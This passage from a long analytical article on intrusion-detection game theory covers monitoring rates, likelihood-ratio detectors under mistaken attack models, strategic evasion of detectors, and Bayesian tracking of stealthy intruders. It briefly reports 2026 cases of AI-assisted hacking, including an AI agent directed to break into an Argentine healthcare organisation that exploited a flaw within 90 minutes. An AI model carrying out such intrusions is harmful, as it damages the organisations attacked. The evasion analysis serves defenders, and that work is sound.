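| Monitoring rate | Detection rate | Loss if g = 2 | Loss if g = 4 | Loss if the attacker always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 41.7% | 33.3% | 0.42 | 1.25 | 17.08 |
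| 100% | 80% | 1 | 1 | 6 |

A defender who believes that g is 4 when it is really 2 monitors 41.7% of the time. The attacker sees that attacking is unprofitable and stays away, so the defender loses only 0.42 per period, all from monitoring. Monitoring slightly more than 25% of the time would have deterred this attacker, so about 0.17 of that loss is unnecessary. The total loss is lower than in the equilibrium with the correct g, where the defender monitors 25% of the time and some attacks still occur.

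If the attacker doesn't notice the extra monitoring and keeps attacking in 5% of periods, the defender loses 1.25, the same as before, because at that attack rate each unit spent on monitoring prevents one unit of damage.

Constant monitoring is the minimax defence in this game. With it, the defender never loses more than 6, whatever g is, and loses only 1 if the monitoring keeps the attacker away. It isn't part of a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacks stop, the defender is better off not monitoring. A defender may also lack the money for it, or have too many machines to watch them all.

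A Stackelberg commitment, which Avenhaus and colleagues call *leadership*, can deter attacks without constant monitoring. In this example, a defender who commits to monitoring slightly more than 25% of the time deters an attacker with g = 2 and loses only about 0.25. Lin and colleagues prove for their own game that the best commitment never leaves the defender worse off than a Nash equilibrium, if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. But both results depend on the defender having the right payoffs. If g is really 4, the attacker learns from the announcement that it is safe to attack every time, and the defender loses 20.25.

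Because the two mistakes lead to such different losses, even a small doubt about g should change the defence. Suppose the defender thinks that g is probably 2 but might be 4, and can commit to a rate slightly above either 25% or 41.7%. Choosing the higher rate increases the defender's loss by 0.17 per period if g is 2, but reduces it by almost 20 if g is 4. The higher rate is therefore better if the probability that g is 4 exceeds about 0.8%.

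Overestimating does more harm when monitoring one thing means neglecting another. In the game with three machines, a defender who values the second machine at 9 when it is worth 3 watches it 60% of the time and the first machine 40%. An attack on the first machine then causes an average loss of 3.6, compared with 2 under the correct defence.

### What the detection rate leaves out

In the monitoring game, the detection rate is 20% whether the defender loses 1.25 or 20.25 per period. The rate is the share of attacks that are detected, so it doesn't show how many attacks occur. A security team that tested its system with staged break-ins would get the same result before and after the attacker's payoffs changed.

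A defender who counts detected attacks should discover the mistake fairly soon, because the expected number over 100 periods is one if g is 2 and 20 if g is 4. But at 20.25 per period, even a short delay causes a large loss. Counting doesn't help against an intruder who needs to succeed only once.

The detection rate can also mislead a defender who is comparing two systems. If g is 4, moving from 25% to 41.7% monitoring reduces the loss from 20.25 to 1.25, or to about 0.42 if the defender monitors slightly more and the attacker stays away altogether. The detection rate rises by only 13 percentage points, which may seem too little to justify two-thirds more monitoring.

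### Falling attack costs in 2026

Attackers' costs changed noticeably in the autumn of 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 24 officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software originally designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but neither the attacks nor the weaknesses they exploited were new. Johnson also describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave it almost no further instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

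In the monitoring game, reducing the effort an attack takes raises both of the attacker's payoffs. Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 5, the effort subtracts 3, and the punishment for a detected attack subtracts 5. The attacker then nets 2 from an undetected attack and loses 8 on a detected one, as in the original example. If new tools cut the effort to 1, the attacker nets 4 or loses 6. The detection rate needed for deterrence doubles from 20% to 40%, although the techniques and the damage are the same. A defender who keeps monitoring 25% of the time now faces constant attacks.

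Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the new tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. Easier detection helps defenders but may not be enough, because even if monitoring caught every attack (d = 1), the defender in this example would have to monitor 40% of the time.

Deterrence becomes harder still if attackers face no real punishment, as may be true of criminals in another country, because a detected attacker loses only the effort. If an attack is worth 5 and takes an effort of 1, the defender would have to catch 80% of attacks to deter the attacker, which requires constant monitoring when d = 0.8. If the effort falls below 1, no amount of monitoring will deter the attacker, and the defender should expect an attack in every period.

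Some models rule out this situation by assumption. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) assumes that an attack costs more than the damage it can do to a protected target but less than the damage it can do to an unprotected one. This keeps the game from being trivial and guarantees that protection makes an attack unprofitable. The assumption would fail if attack tools were cheap enough.

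Automation can also give the attacker an action that the model left out, even if it uses no new techniques. Johnson describes tools that try to exploit all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. The game with three machines allows only one attack at a time, so the defender could safely ignore the machine worth 1. An attacker who hits all three at once causes expected damage of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, above the cap of 2. The defender's best response to that attack is to watch only the machine worth 6, which still leaves a loss of 4.

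The NCSC mostly advised prevention. Its officials wrote that good security practice would stop nearly everything they had seen. In the game, patching a weakness lowers the attacker's expected gain, so a lower detection rate is enough for deterrence. But the attackers' capabilities were still changing. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of the most advanced AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

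## How much detection is lost when the statistical model of an attack is wrong?

The loss can be negligible or almost total. In one simple case, a detector that catches 75% of the attacks it was designed for catches 20% of attacks that differ moderately from them, and 1% of attacks that leave none of the expected traces. This can happen even if the defender is right about the attacker's payoffs and actions, because the defender may still expect the wrong pattern of traffic.

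### The best test when the model is right

A likelihood-ratio detector uses two models, one of normal activity and one of an attack. For each batch of data it calculates:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the data under the attack model) / (probability of the data under the normal model)

A likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the observed data under a model of the attack by its probability under a model of normal activity, and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, if both models are right, no other test has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate.

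The reason is easiest to see as a budgeting problem. Suppose that an hour of activity on a user's account shows one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Share of normal hours | Share of attack hours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ins to many servers in a row | 0.5% | 40% | 80 |
| Large transfer to an outside address | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| Year-end accounts run | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 98.6% | 39.9% | 0.4 |

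The defender can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%. Flagging a pattern adds its share of normal hours to the false-alarm rate and its share of attack hours to the detection rate, so the defender should start with the patterns that have the highest ratio of attack share to normal share. The first two bring the false-alarm rate to 1% and catch 60% of attacks. An anomaly detector has no data on attack hours, so it starts with the patterns that are rarest in normal hours. It flags the accounts run, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate even though it is evidence against an attack. The detector can then flag only one of the two useful patterns without exceeding 1%, so it catches about 40% of attacks at best.

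All of this depends on the attack column. If intruders stop logging in to many servers and send data out in small pieces, the likelihood-ratio detector catches none of them. In *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021) call it optimistic to assume that both distributions are known, but note that the likelihood-ratio test is popular even when they aren't, because it is simple.

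### Aiming at the wrong attack

Suppose a detector measures several features of network traffic, such as connection counts and transfer sizes. In normal activity the features are independent, and each follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack shifts the averages. The length of the shift measures how strong the attack's traces are, and its direction describes which features move and in what proportions. Let the length be 3 and the false-alarm rate 1%.

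With these data, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far an observation lies along the direction in the attack model. Normal activity lies more than 2.33 units along it 1% of the time, so that is the threshold. An attack in the modelled direction moves the average to 3 and crosses the threshold 75% of the time. If the attack's direction differs from the model's by an angle θ, only part of the shift counts:

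detection rate = Φ(3·cos θ − 2.33)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

| Angle between the modelled attack and the real one | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0° | 75% |
| 30° | 61% |
| 45° | 42% |
| 60° | 20% |
| 90° | 1% |
| 120° | less than 0.01% |

At 90° the attack doesn't move the features along the modelled direction, so the detector flags attacks no more often than normal activity. Beyond 90° the attack moves the features the opposite way from the model, so the detector flags attacks less often than normal activity. This can happen, for instance, when an attack reduces a machine's traffic but the defender expects an increase.

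A defender who doesn't want to guess the attack's direction can use an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when activity is too far from the centre of normal activity. It detects attacks equally well in every direction. With two features, the distance threshold is 3.03 and the detector catches 55% of attacks. With twenty features, more random variation adds up, so the threshold has to rise to 6.13 and the detector catches only 16%.

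How accurate an attack model must be to be useful depends on the number of features. With two features, the aimed detector does better than the anomaly detector only if the model is within about 35° of the real attack. With twenty, the model can be off by up to about 64° before the anomaly detector does better, so even a crude model is worth having.

The defender can also use partial knowledge. The table gives the detection rate with twenty features, if what the defender believes is true:

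| What the defender knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The exact direction | 75% |
| That it is one of two directions at right angles | 67% |
| Which two features move, but not in what proportions | 55% |
| That a single feature rises, but not which one | 39% |
| Nothing | 16% |

For the 67%, the defender runs two aimed detectors and gives each half of the false-alarm budget. That costs 8 percentage points compared with knowing the direction, whereas betting everything on the wrong one of the two would cost 74. (A single detector aimed halfway between them would catch only 42%.)

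Getting the attack's strength wrong does not reduce detection here. A defender who assumes a shift of length 1 in the right direction ranks every observation in the same order as one who assumes a length of 10, and both would set the same threshold, 2.33, for a 1% false-alarm rate. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas prove more generally that if the assumed distributions are blends of the true ones, of a particular mathematical kind, some threshold makes the test as good as the best one. The defender still has to find that threshold, for example by measuring false alarms on normal traffic, because calculating it from the assumed strength of the attack would reintroduce the error.

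### When more data makes things worse

Collecting more data usually helps even a badly aimed detector. If the defender combines n independent observations and keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, the effective shift grows in proportion to √n. A detector that is 60° off needs four times as much data as a correctly aimed one to reach the same detection rate.

The result is different if the defender instead raises an alarm whenever the data are more likely under the attack model than under the normal model, which means fixing the likelihood-ratio threshold at 1. According to Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, this rule works only if the real attack is closer to the attack model than to the normal model in *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. In the Gaussian example, with the assumed length correct, this condition fails beyond 60°, and each further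 observation then makes the defender more confident that there is no attack.

When the model of an attack is wrong, observing more events can quickly make detection less likely. Suppose that half of all events in normal activity are of a certain kind, and the defender expects an attack to raise the share to 90%. With a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1, the alarm goes off when the share exceeds about 73%. An attacker who keeps it at 70% triggers the alarm about 22% of the time if the defender looks at 100 events, 9% of the time with 400 events and 0.25% of the time with 1,600.

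Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also compare a wrong model with tampering, where the models are right but an adversary alters the observations. For errors of the same small size, measured by relative entropy or similar quantities, the tests are more sensitive to a wrong model than to tampering.

### What it costs to assume nothing

Security data often consist of categories, such as which port a connection uses, rather than values that follow a bell curve. A standard anomaly detector for such data is the Hoeffding test, which Wassily Hoeffding proposed in the 1960s. It compares the observed frequencies of the categories with their usual frequencies and raises an alarm if the relative entropy between them is too large.

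Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024), in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests*, work out how much this test loses by not knowing the attack. For a large number n of observations, the probability of missing an attack is roughly given by:

−ln(probability of a miss) ≈ n·D − c·√(n·V)

D is the relative entropy between normal activity and the attack, V measures how much the evidence varies from one observation to the next, and c depends on the test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, c is 2.33 for the likelihood-ratio detector, 3.03 for the Hoeffding test with three categories, and 6.13 for the Hoeffding test with 21 categories. These values match the thresholds in the Gaussian example.

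The term n·D is the same for both tests and grows faster than the other term, so the Hoeffding test's loss is negligible with unlimited data, but it can be large with limited data. The number of observations needed for n·D to overtake the other term is proportional to c². With 21 categories, the Hoeffding test needs about seven times as many observations as the likelihood-ratio detector to reach that point, but with three categories it needs only 1.7 times as many.

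The defender can compromise by assuming the general form of the attack and estimating the rest from the data. In a *generalized likelihood-ratio test*, the defender finds the version of the attack that best fits the observations and uses it in the likelihood ratio. One such detector, published by Thatte and colleagues in 2008, looks for attempts to overwhelm a server with connections. It models the attack as adding connections at a steady but unknown rate. If the server normally receives 100 connections a second and now receives 130, the best estimate of the attack rate is 30 a second, and the detector measures how much better an attack at that rate explains the data than chance variation does.

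*Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (2009) applies this idea to the Hoeffding test by considering only attacks from a family with a limited number of adjustable parameters. With many categories and few observations, the restricted test does significantly better than the original. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, knowing which two of the twenty features move raises the detection rate from 16% to 55%. If the attack lies outside the family, however, the restricted test may do worse than the original. In the example, an attack on the other eighteen features would trigger the alarm 1% of the time.

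Harsha and colleagues found that replacing relative entropy with certain other measures of distance makes the test better against some attacks and worse against others. They suggest that a defender with partial knowledge could use it to choose the measure.

### A simulated intruder with the wrong habits

*A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (Grana, Wolpert and colleagues, 2016) reports the most direct test of a wrong attack model in intrusion detection. It models an intruder who has already compromised one computer behind the firewall and moves from machine to machine towards the valuable servers, collecting passwords on the way. Grana and colleagues chose to model this movement because intruders change their tools quickly but must move through the network with any tools.

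In the model, every computer sends messages at random times but at a steady average rate, which mathematicians call a Poisson process. A compromised computer keeps sending its usual messages and adds malicious ones at a lower rate. The first malicious message to reach another computer compromises it. The detector records the time, sender and recipient of each message but can't tell which messages are malicious. For a single link out of a computer that may have been compromised from the start, the likelihood ratio is:

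likelihood ratio = e^(−s·T) · (1 + s/r)^k

Here r is the normal rate, s the malicious rate, T the observation time and k the number of messages. With r = 1, s = 0.5 and T = 10, the defender normally expects 10 messages. Seeing 20 gives a ratio of about 22, which is fairly strong evidence of an attack, while seeing 2 gives 0.015. For a whole network, the detector has to average over every order and timing in which the intruder could have compromised the machines. Grana and colleagues approximate this average by simulating many possible intrusions.

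They compared the likelihood-ratio detector with a simple anomaly detector, which uses only the probability of the data under the normal model. Each comparison on their invented networks used 200 simulated runs with an intruder and 200 without. When the attack model was right, the likelihood-ratio detector did at least as well as the anomaly detector at every false-alarm rate, both for a patient intruder, whose malicious traffic was 3% of the normal rate, and for a hasty one at 50%. In most cases it was clearly better even at false-alarm rates below 5%.

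Then they made the attack model wrong in three ways:

- The detector allowed for an intruder who might take any path to the target, but the real one took only the central path. The likelihood-ratio detector was never worse than the anomaly detector, but its advantage was largest at a false-alarm rate of around 50%, which no security team could tolerate. At low rates the gain was modest.
- The detector used the wrong rates for the malicious messages, with random errors of typically 10%, 20% or 30%. It still did better than the anomaly detector, and the size of the errors made little or no difference.
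- The detector expected the intruder to follow a central path, but the intruder also probed machines on either side. Again the likelihood-ratio detector came out ahead, although it treated all the traffic to the side machines as normal and the anomaly detector could use it as evidence.

The Gaussian example suggests why wrong rates reduced detection so little. If the errors on different links are independent, errors of 30% rotate the modelled direction by only about 17°, which would lower a detection rate of 75% to 71%.

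The side machines are a mild mismatch for a different reason. The intruder still left every trace the detector checked for, along with others it ignored. In all three tests, the intruder used at least some of the modelled links. An intruder who avoided them altogether would correspond to the 90° case, where the anomaly detector should easily outperform the likelihood-ratio detector. Grana and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees the likelihood-ratio detector will do better once the attack model is wrong.

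### How far the simulations can be trusted

The simple anomaly detector is also a weak baseline because it raises an alarm whenever the data are improbable, even if the network is unusually quiet. In the example with 10 expected messages, the chance of exactly 2 is 0.23% and the chance of exactly 20 is 0.19%, so the detector treats them as about equally suspicious, although an intruder in this model only adds messages. Grana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention that an earlier detector, PathScan, avoids it by testing only for increases. They expected their own detector to outperform PathScan too, because it uses more information about the attacker, but they didn't run the comparison. Some of the advantage they measured may come simply from ignoring quiet periods.

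Two hundred runs without an intruder are also too few to give reliable results at low false-alarm rates, because the result at a 1% rate depends on two runs.

To make the networks more realistic, Grana and colleagues used log-in records from 22,284 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They extracted two small, busy parts of the network, estimated normal message rates from an hour of data and simulated intruders starting from five different machines in each. The likelihood-ratio detector was better every time, but both detectors did worse than on the invented networks, partly because an intruder could reach so few machines. From one starting point, only 3 of 21 computers could be compromised, and normal traffic on the rest masked the signal.

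These runs used real network layouts but simulated messages, and the detector was given the intruder's true rates. The normal traffic always followed the steady random process that both detectors assumed, whereas real traffic rises and falls over the working day. So the experiments test a wrong model of the attacker only when the model of normal activity is right.

Another problem is that false alarms add up across a large network. Each Los Alamos run lasted an hour, so a defender who divided the laboratory's network into groups of 21 computers and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate on each would get about 50 false alarms an hour, while Collins's rule allows one per eight-hour shift.

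Finally, the simulated intruder doesn't react to the detector. An intruder who knew which links the detector was watching could choose others.

### Attackers who choose their traces

In *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of 25 years of research, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) also criticise many defences for assuming that the attacker has a fixed strategy and ignores possible countermeasures. They consider it too pessimistic in many cases to prepare for an attacker who knows everything, since attackers often can't learn that much and the resulting defences may be complicated and perform poorly. They recommend game theory instead.

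In the Gaussian example with twenty features, an attacker who knows the detector's direction and can choose any attack direction will choose one at 90° to it, which lowers the detection rate to 1%. A defender who takes the pessimistic approach and prepares for such an attacker can guarantee a detection rate of at most 16%, by using the anomaly detector.

That anomaly detector is also a likelihood-ratio detector, because a defender who modelled the attacker as choosing a direction at random, with every direction equally likely, would arrive at the same test. Statisticians call this random choice the *least favourable distribution*, meaning the attack model that is hardest to detect even with the best test. Designing a test for it is the usual way to get a guarantee against every attack on a list. The guarantee can be much better if the list is short. If the attacker can choose between only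 two directions, at right angles to each other, the detection rate can't be pushed below about 67%.

### What an attacker pays to look normal

Real attackers can't always change their traces freely, because the attack has to achieve something. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) models this constraint as a penalty. The attacker sits between a user and the detector and can alter the user's messages, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of relative entropy between the altered messages and the originals. The attacker tries to keep both the detection rate and the penalty low.

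A *passive* detector doesn't know that anybody is altering the messages. It applies the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, and the attacker's best response is to make every message that would trigger an alarm less likely by the same factor. If the detection rate was d, it becomes:

new detection rate = d·e^(−1/λ) / (d·e^(−1/λ) + 1 − d)

For a detector that started with a 75% detection rate, this gives 52% when λ = 1, 29% when λ = 0.5 and 2% when λ = 0.2. The attacker doesn't change normal users' messages, so the false-alarm rate stays the same and the defender can't use it to notice the loss.

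A *proactive* detector accounts for the expected alterations when it classifies a message. The attacker responds by blending the two distributions over a middle range, so that every message there is equally strong evidence of an attack and the detector can't tell them apart.

Hu and colleagues compare detectors by their *equilibrium ROC curves*, in which the attacker adjusts to every threshold. When altering messages carries no penalty for the attacker, the passive detector's curve drops to zero, and when the penalty is very high, the curve becomes the ordinary ROC curve. In their numerical tests, the proactive detector's curve lies above the passive detector's but below the curve with no attacker.

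Their case study uses 25,193 connections from KDD Cup 1999, a benchmark built from a simulated US Air Force network. The detector uses only whether a log-in failed, which happened in about 97% of intrusions and 29% of normal connections. (The paper's text swaps the two rates, but its results caption has them right.) A passive detector that flags every failed log-in would catch 97% of intrusions. With λ = 0.2, the formula reduces this to 16%, which is lower than the 29% false-alarm rate, so the defender would do better to raise alarms at random.

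The case study illustrates the theory well but provides little evidence about practical detection. Even with no attacker in the middle, the single feature it uses detects only about 3% of intrusions at a 1% false-alarm rate. Nearly half of the connections are intrusions, far more than in a real network.

Hu and colleagues also tested a robust detector designed for a least favourable distribution, and the proactive detector did better over most of the curve. A robust detector can only guard against the alterations its design allows for. This design assumed that no probability would rise by more than 30% or fall by more than half. Only 3.4% of intruders' log-ins succeed, so within those limits an attacker could raise the figure to 4.4% at most. The attacker who beats the passive detector raises it to 84%.

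To predict how the attacker will alter the messages, the proactive detector needs to know λ, which represents the attacker's penalty for changing the attack's traces. The defender therefore has to guess this penalty instead of the traces themselves.

### When the cheapest attack is the one to expect

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, give the attacker a set of possible distributions, each with its own cost. The attacker picks one, and the defender sees n independent observations from it before deciding whether there is an attack. Their payoffs are:

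attacker's payoff = (probability of a miss) − (cost of the chosen distribution)

defender's payoff = −(probability of a miss) − γ · (probability of a false alarm)

Here γ is the weight the defender gives to false alarms. In equilibrium, the defender can always use a likelihood-ratio test with the attacker's mixture of distributions as the attack model.

Yasodharan and Loiseau can't calculate that mixture in general, but they prove that under certain conditions the defender hardly needs it. With enough observations the defender will catch almost any attack on the list, so the attacker gains little from putting more effort into a disguise and stays close to the distribution that takes the least effort. The errors then shrink at the same exponential rate as if the attacker had always used that distribution.

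In one example, normal activity produces a certain symbol 50% of the time. The attacker can choose any share from 70% to 90%, and 80% has the lowest cost in the game. The total error shrinks roughly like e^(−0.054n), where n is the number of observations, just as in an ordinary test of 50% against 80%.

The result's main condition, without which it fails, is that every available attack must be sufficiently far from normal. In a second example, the attacker can go as low as 60% but incurs a penalty of 0.03 for each percentage point away from 90%. The errors of an ordinary test of 50% against 90% would shrink like e^(−0.111n), but in equilibrium the rate is only about 0.032, so the defender needs three and a half times as many observations for the same accuracy.

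This happens for the same reason that more data was harmful earlier. A test designed for 90% raises an alarm at about 73%, so an attacker who moves to 70% takes a penalty of 0.6 but almost always escapes if n is large, for a net gain of nearly 0.4. The defender has to lower the threshold to prepare for that. Knowing the attack with the smallest penalty is therefore enough only if the attacker has no disguise that passes the test built for that attack, or would lose too much by using one.

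If every distribution costs the same, the problem becomes ordinary minimax testing. Yasodharan and Loiseau think that defenders can estimate the costs to some extent in applications such as detecting doctored images. They don't test this on intrusion data.

### Strategies that are best whatever the other side does

In some detection games, neither player has to predict the other, because each has a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the opponent does. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, found dominant strategies for both sides in a game where the attacker can alter a limited share of the data, normal data as well as attack data. In a network, altering normal data could mean sending harmless traffic that sets off false alarms until the detection system is overwhelmed.

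The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs, so only the overall pattern of changes matters to the attacker. The dominant attack is to choose a permitted pattern at random, then choose at random among the changes that fit it. This works because the number of patterns grows much more slowly than the probabilities of error shrink, so the attacker chooses the best pattern often enough. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector or what normal activity looks like.

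The dominant defence applies when the defender must keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit whatever the attacker does. For each observed sequence, the defender considers the original sequences that the attacker could have altered to produce it, finds the one that looks most normal, and raises an alarm if even that one is too unusual. This requires a model of normal activity and a limit on how much of the data the attacker can alter, but no model of the attack. If the attacker alters only attack data, the dominant defence is essentially the Hoeffding test.

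No defence works if the attacker can alter enough of the data. Suppose a symbol makes up 50% of normal data and 80% of attack data. If the attacker can change 15% of the symbols in each, both can end up at 65%, and the defender can't tell normal data from attack data.

Tondi and colleagues also study a version in which the defender minimises a weighted sum of misses and false alarms instead of limiting false alarms. The defence is no longer dominant in this version, so the defender finds the best test by assuming, reasonably but without certainty, that the attacker will use the dominant attack.

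These strategies are dominant only in the sense that they give the best exponential rate as the number of observations grows. The Hoeffding test is as good by that standard as a likelihood-ratio detector that knows the attack exactly, even though it may need several times as much data. The guarantee for the dominant attack is even looser: no other attack causes more than (n + 1)^(A(A − 1)) times as many misses as it does, where n is the number of observations and A is the number of different symbols. With two symbols and 1,000 observations, that factor is about a million.

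## Why does a defender who tracks an intrusion over time need a model of the attacker?

The defender needs a model of the attacker to interpret both alerts and periods without them. A one-shot test can use a model of normal activity alone, though it detects intrusions less reliably. But many defenders watch the same network for weeks and keep a *belief*, the current probability that an intrusion is under way. The formula for updating this belief includes the attacker's strategy, so the defender has to supply one. If that strategy is wrong, watching for longer can make the defender more confident in a false conclusion.

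### Where the strategy enters

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, model an attacker who compromises servers one at a time. In each period the attacker either tries to take another server or waits. The defender either restores all the servers, which interrupts service, or waits. The attacker sees everything, including the alerts, while the defender sees only the alerts and updates the belief by Bayes' theorem:

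new belief in s′ ∝ z(o | s′) · Σ b(s) · π(a | s, b) · f(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over every possible earlier number of compromised servers, s, and every attacker action, a. The old belief is b(s), f is the probability that the number changes from s to s′ given the attacker's and defender's actions, and z is the probability of seeing the alerts o when s′ servers are compromised. The sign ∝ means the defender rescales the results to add up to 1.

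The remaining term, π, is the attacker's strategy. A defender can measure z by staging attacks on a copy of the network, as Hammar and colleagues did, and can estimate f in the same way. But the defender can't learn π from staged attacks, because the defender decides when they happen.

The choice of π can change the answer. Suppose a single server triggers an alert in 50% of periods if an intruder is inside and in 5% if not. It starts clean, and five periods pass without an alert.

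| Assumed chance of a break-in per period | Belief after five silent periods |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 75% |

The sensor and the five quiet periods are the same in every row. In the last row, the defender thinks a break-in has almost certainly happened by now, and the quiet periods aren't enough evidence to outweigh that belief.

### How silence can look like safety

The strategy matters after the break-in too, if the intruder can choose how much noise to make. Suppose an active intruder triggers an alert in 95% of periods, and an idle one in 5%, the same as harmless activity. A defender who assumes that the intruder is active half the time expects:

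P(alert | intrusion) = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%

Let the belief start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and ignore new break-ins. A silent period has a probability of 50% with the assumed intruder and 95% without one, so it multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.95. After five silent periods the odds are:

(1/9) × (0.50/0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.0045

The defender's belief that an intruder is present has fallen to about 0.45%. But if the real intruder is lying idle, the defender's calculation is correct and the assumed strategy is wrong. Silence is then equally likely with or without an intruder, so the belief should have stayed at 10%.

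This delays the response to later alerts. In Hammar and colleagues' cost settings, restoring a clean server costs 1, restoring a compromised one gains 1, and leaving a compromised server alone for a period costs 1. A defender who looks only one period ahead should therefore restore the server once the believed probability of compromise reaches one-third. If that probability starts at 10%, a single alert raises it to 53%, and the defender restores the server. If it starts at 0.45%, one alert raises it to 4.3% and a second to 31%, so the defender waits for a third alert.

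Watching for longer does not help the defender detect an intruder who is active in fewer than about 19% of periods. Alerts then occur in fewer than 22% of all periods, and at that rate the silent periods lower the defender's belief that an intruder is present by more than the alerts raise it. The belief therefore drifts towards zero.

An intruder who knows the defender's threshold for responding can deliberately avoid crossing it. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) studies a defender who is unsure whether an attacker is present. The defender updates the probability of an attacker from noisy alerts and responds when it passes a threshold. A ransomware attacker who can see the threshold calculates how much each move might raise that probability. When any further move might push it over the threshold, the attacker encrypts the machines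 already taken and ends the game.

In the one-server example, such an intruder would act only when the defender's belief is below about 4.8%, so that one alert can't raise the belief to one-third. That allows one noisy action every four or five periods. The intruder's main remaining risk is a false alarm in a quiet period, which would come after about 20 quiet periods on average. By then the intruder would have acted about five times.

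Galinkin and colleagues consider an attacker with so much knowledge unrealistic. They also found that automated defenders trained against one learned worse plans than they could have, so choosing π by assuming the best-informed attacker can weaken the defense.

### Calculating the strategy

A defender could instead derive π from the game. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response at every stage, and the defender updates its belief using the attacker's equilibrium strategy. For a single server, Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender's best response is to restore the server when the belief is above some threshold, and the attacker's is to break in only while the belief is below another.

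The game is zero-sum, so the usual cap on the expected cost would hold even if the attacker departed from π and made the defender's belief wrong, provided the defender has the correct costs, f and z.

The equilibrium is hard to find because the attacker's best strategy depends on the defender's belief, and that belief depends on the attacker's strategy, so the defender has to solve for both together. A standard algorithm for such games failed to converge when the game had ten servers.

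### Estimating the strategy from alerts

If the same game repeats many times, the defender can try to learn the attacker's habits from past actions. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) analyses one way to do this, called *fictitious play*, when neither player knows the other's payoffs. Each player records how often the opponent has used each action and responds as if those frequencies were the opponent's strategy.

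Sensors distort the count. If a is the true frequency of attacks, d the detection rate and f now the false-alarm rate, the defender sees alerts at the rate:

alert rate = a·d + (1 − a)·f

A defender who knows d and f can reverse the distortion:

a = (alert rate − f) / (d − f)

The one-machine game from the first section had a detection rate of two-thirds, a false-alarm rate of one-third, and an equilibrium attack frequency of 20%. The defender would see alerts 40% of the time, and the formula would correctly recover the 20% attack frequency from that figure. The correction fails only if the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, because the sensor then carries no information.

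Nguyen and colleagues also allow *decision errors*, where a player intends one action but carries out another, perhaps because a command gets lost. Players who know their own error rates can compensate completely, so the frequencies of their actions settle where they would have without errors. If players don't know about the errors, the frequencies still settle, but generally at different values. These convergence results cover games with only two actions per side, and they assume both sides keep learning by this rule.

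The correction is also sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed false-alarm rate when attacks are rare. The earlier network had 100 malicious events in a million, a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the defender believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the formula gives an attack frequency about 11 times too high.

A harder problem is that different strategies can produce the same alert rate. In the one-machine game, alerts 40% of the time could come from an attacker who attacks in 20% of periods with a detection rate of two-thirds, or from one who attacks in every period but triggers the sensor only 40% of the time. The defender can't distinguish the two by counting alerts, and so must already know how likely an attack is to trigger the sensor to work out how often the attacker attacks.

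### Learning when every candidate model is wrong

In 2017 the hacking group Sandworm released NotPetya, malware that spread around the world. Hammar and colleagues use the attack to show how a wrong model delays a response. Security researchers first mistook NotPetya for a version of Petya, existing ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ordinary ransomware. It later became clear that the attackers wanted to destroy data, not collect money. Hammar and colleagues do not estimate how much damage the delay caused. The example illustrates a general limit of Bayesian updating, in which an explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

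Their method, Conjectural Online Learning (COL), is for defenders in that position. The defender starts with a set of candidate models of the game, each with a probability, and the true model may not be in the set. A second set contains guesses about how many periods ahead the attacker plans. In each period the defender goes through these steps:

1. Observe the alerts and raise the probabilities of the models and guesses that predicted them best.
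2. Draw one model and one guess at random according to those probabilities, and treat them as true.
3. Update the belief about the number of compromised servers, using the attacker strategy from the previous period's calculation.
4. Work out what an attacker with the assumed planning horizon would do next.
5. Compare the available actions by simulating the next few periods, with a simple fallback rule after that, and take the action with the lowest expected cost.

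Simulating ahead from a fallback rule in this way is called *rollout*. In the experiments, the defender's fallback rule is to restore the servers when the probability of any compromise reaches 75%.

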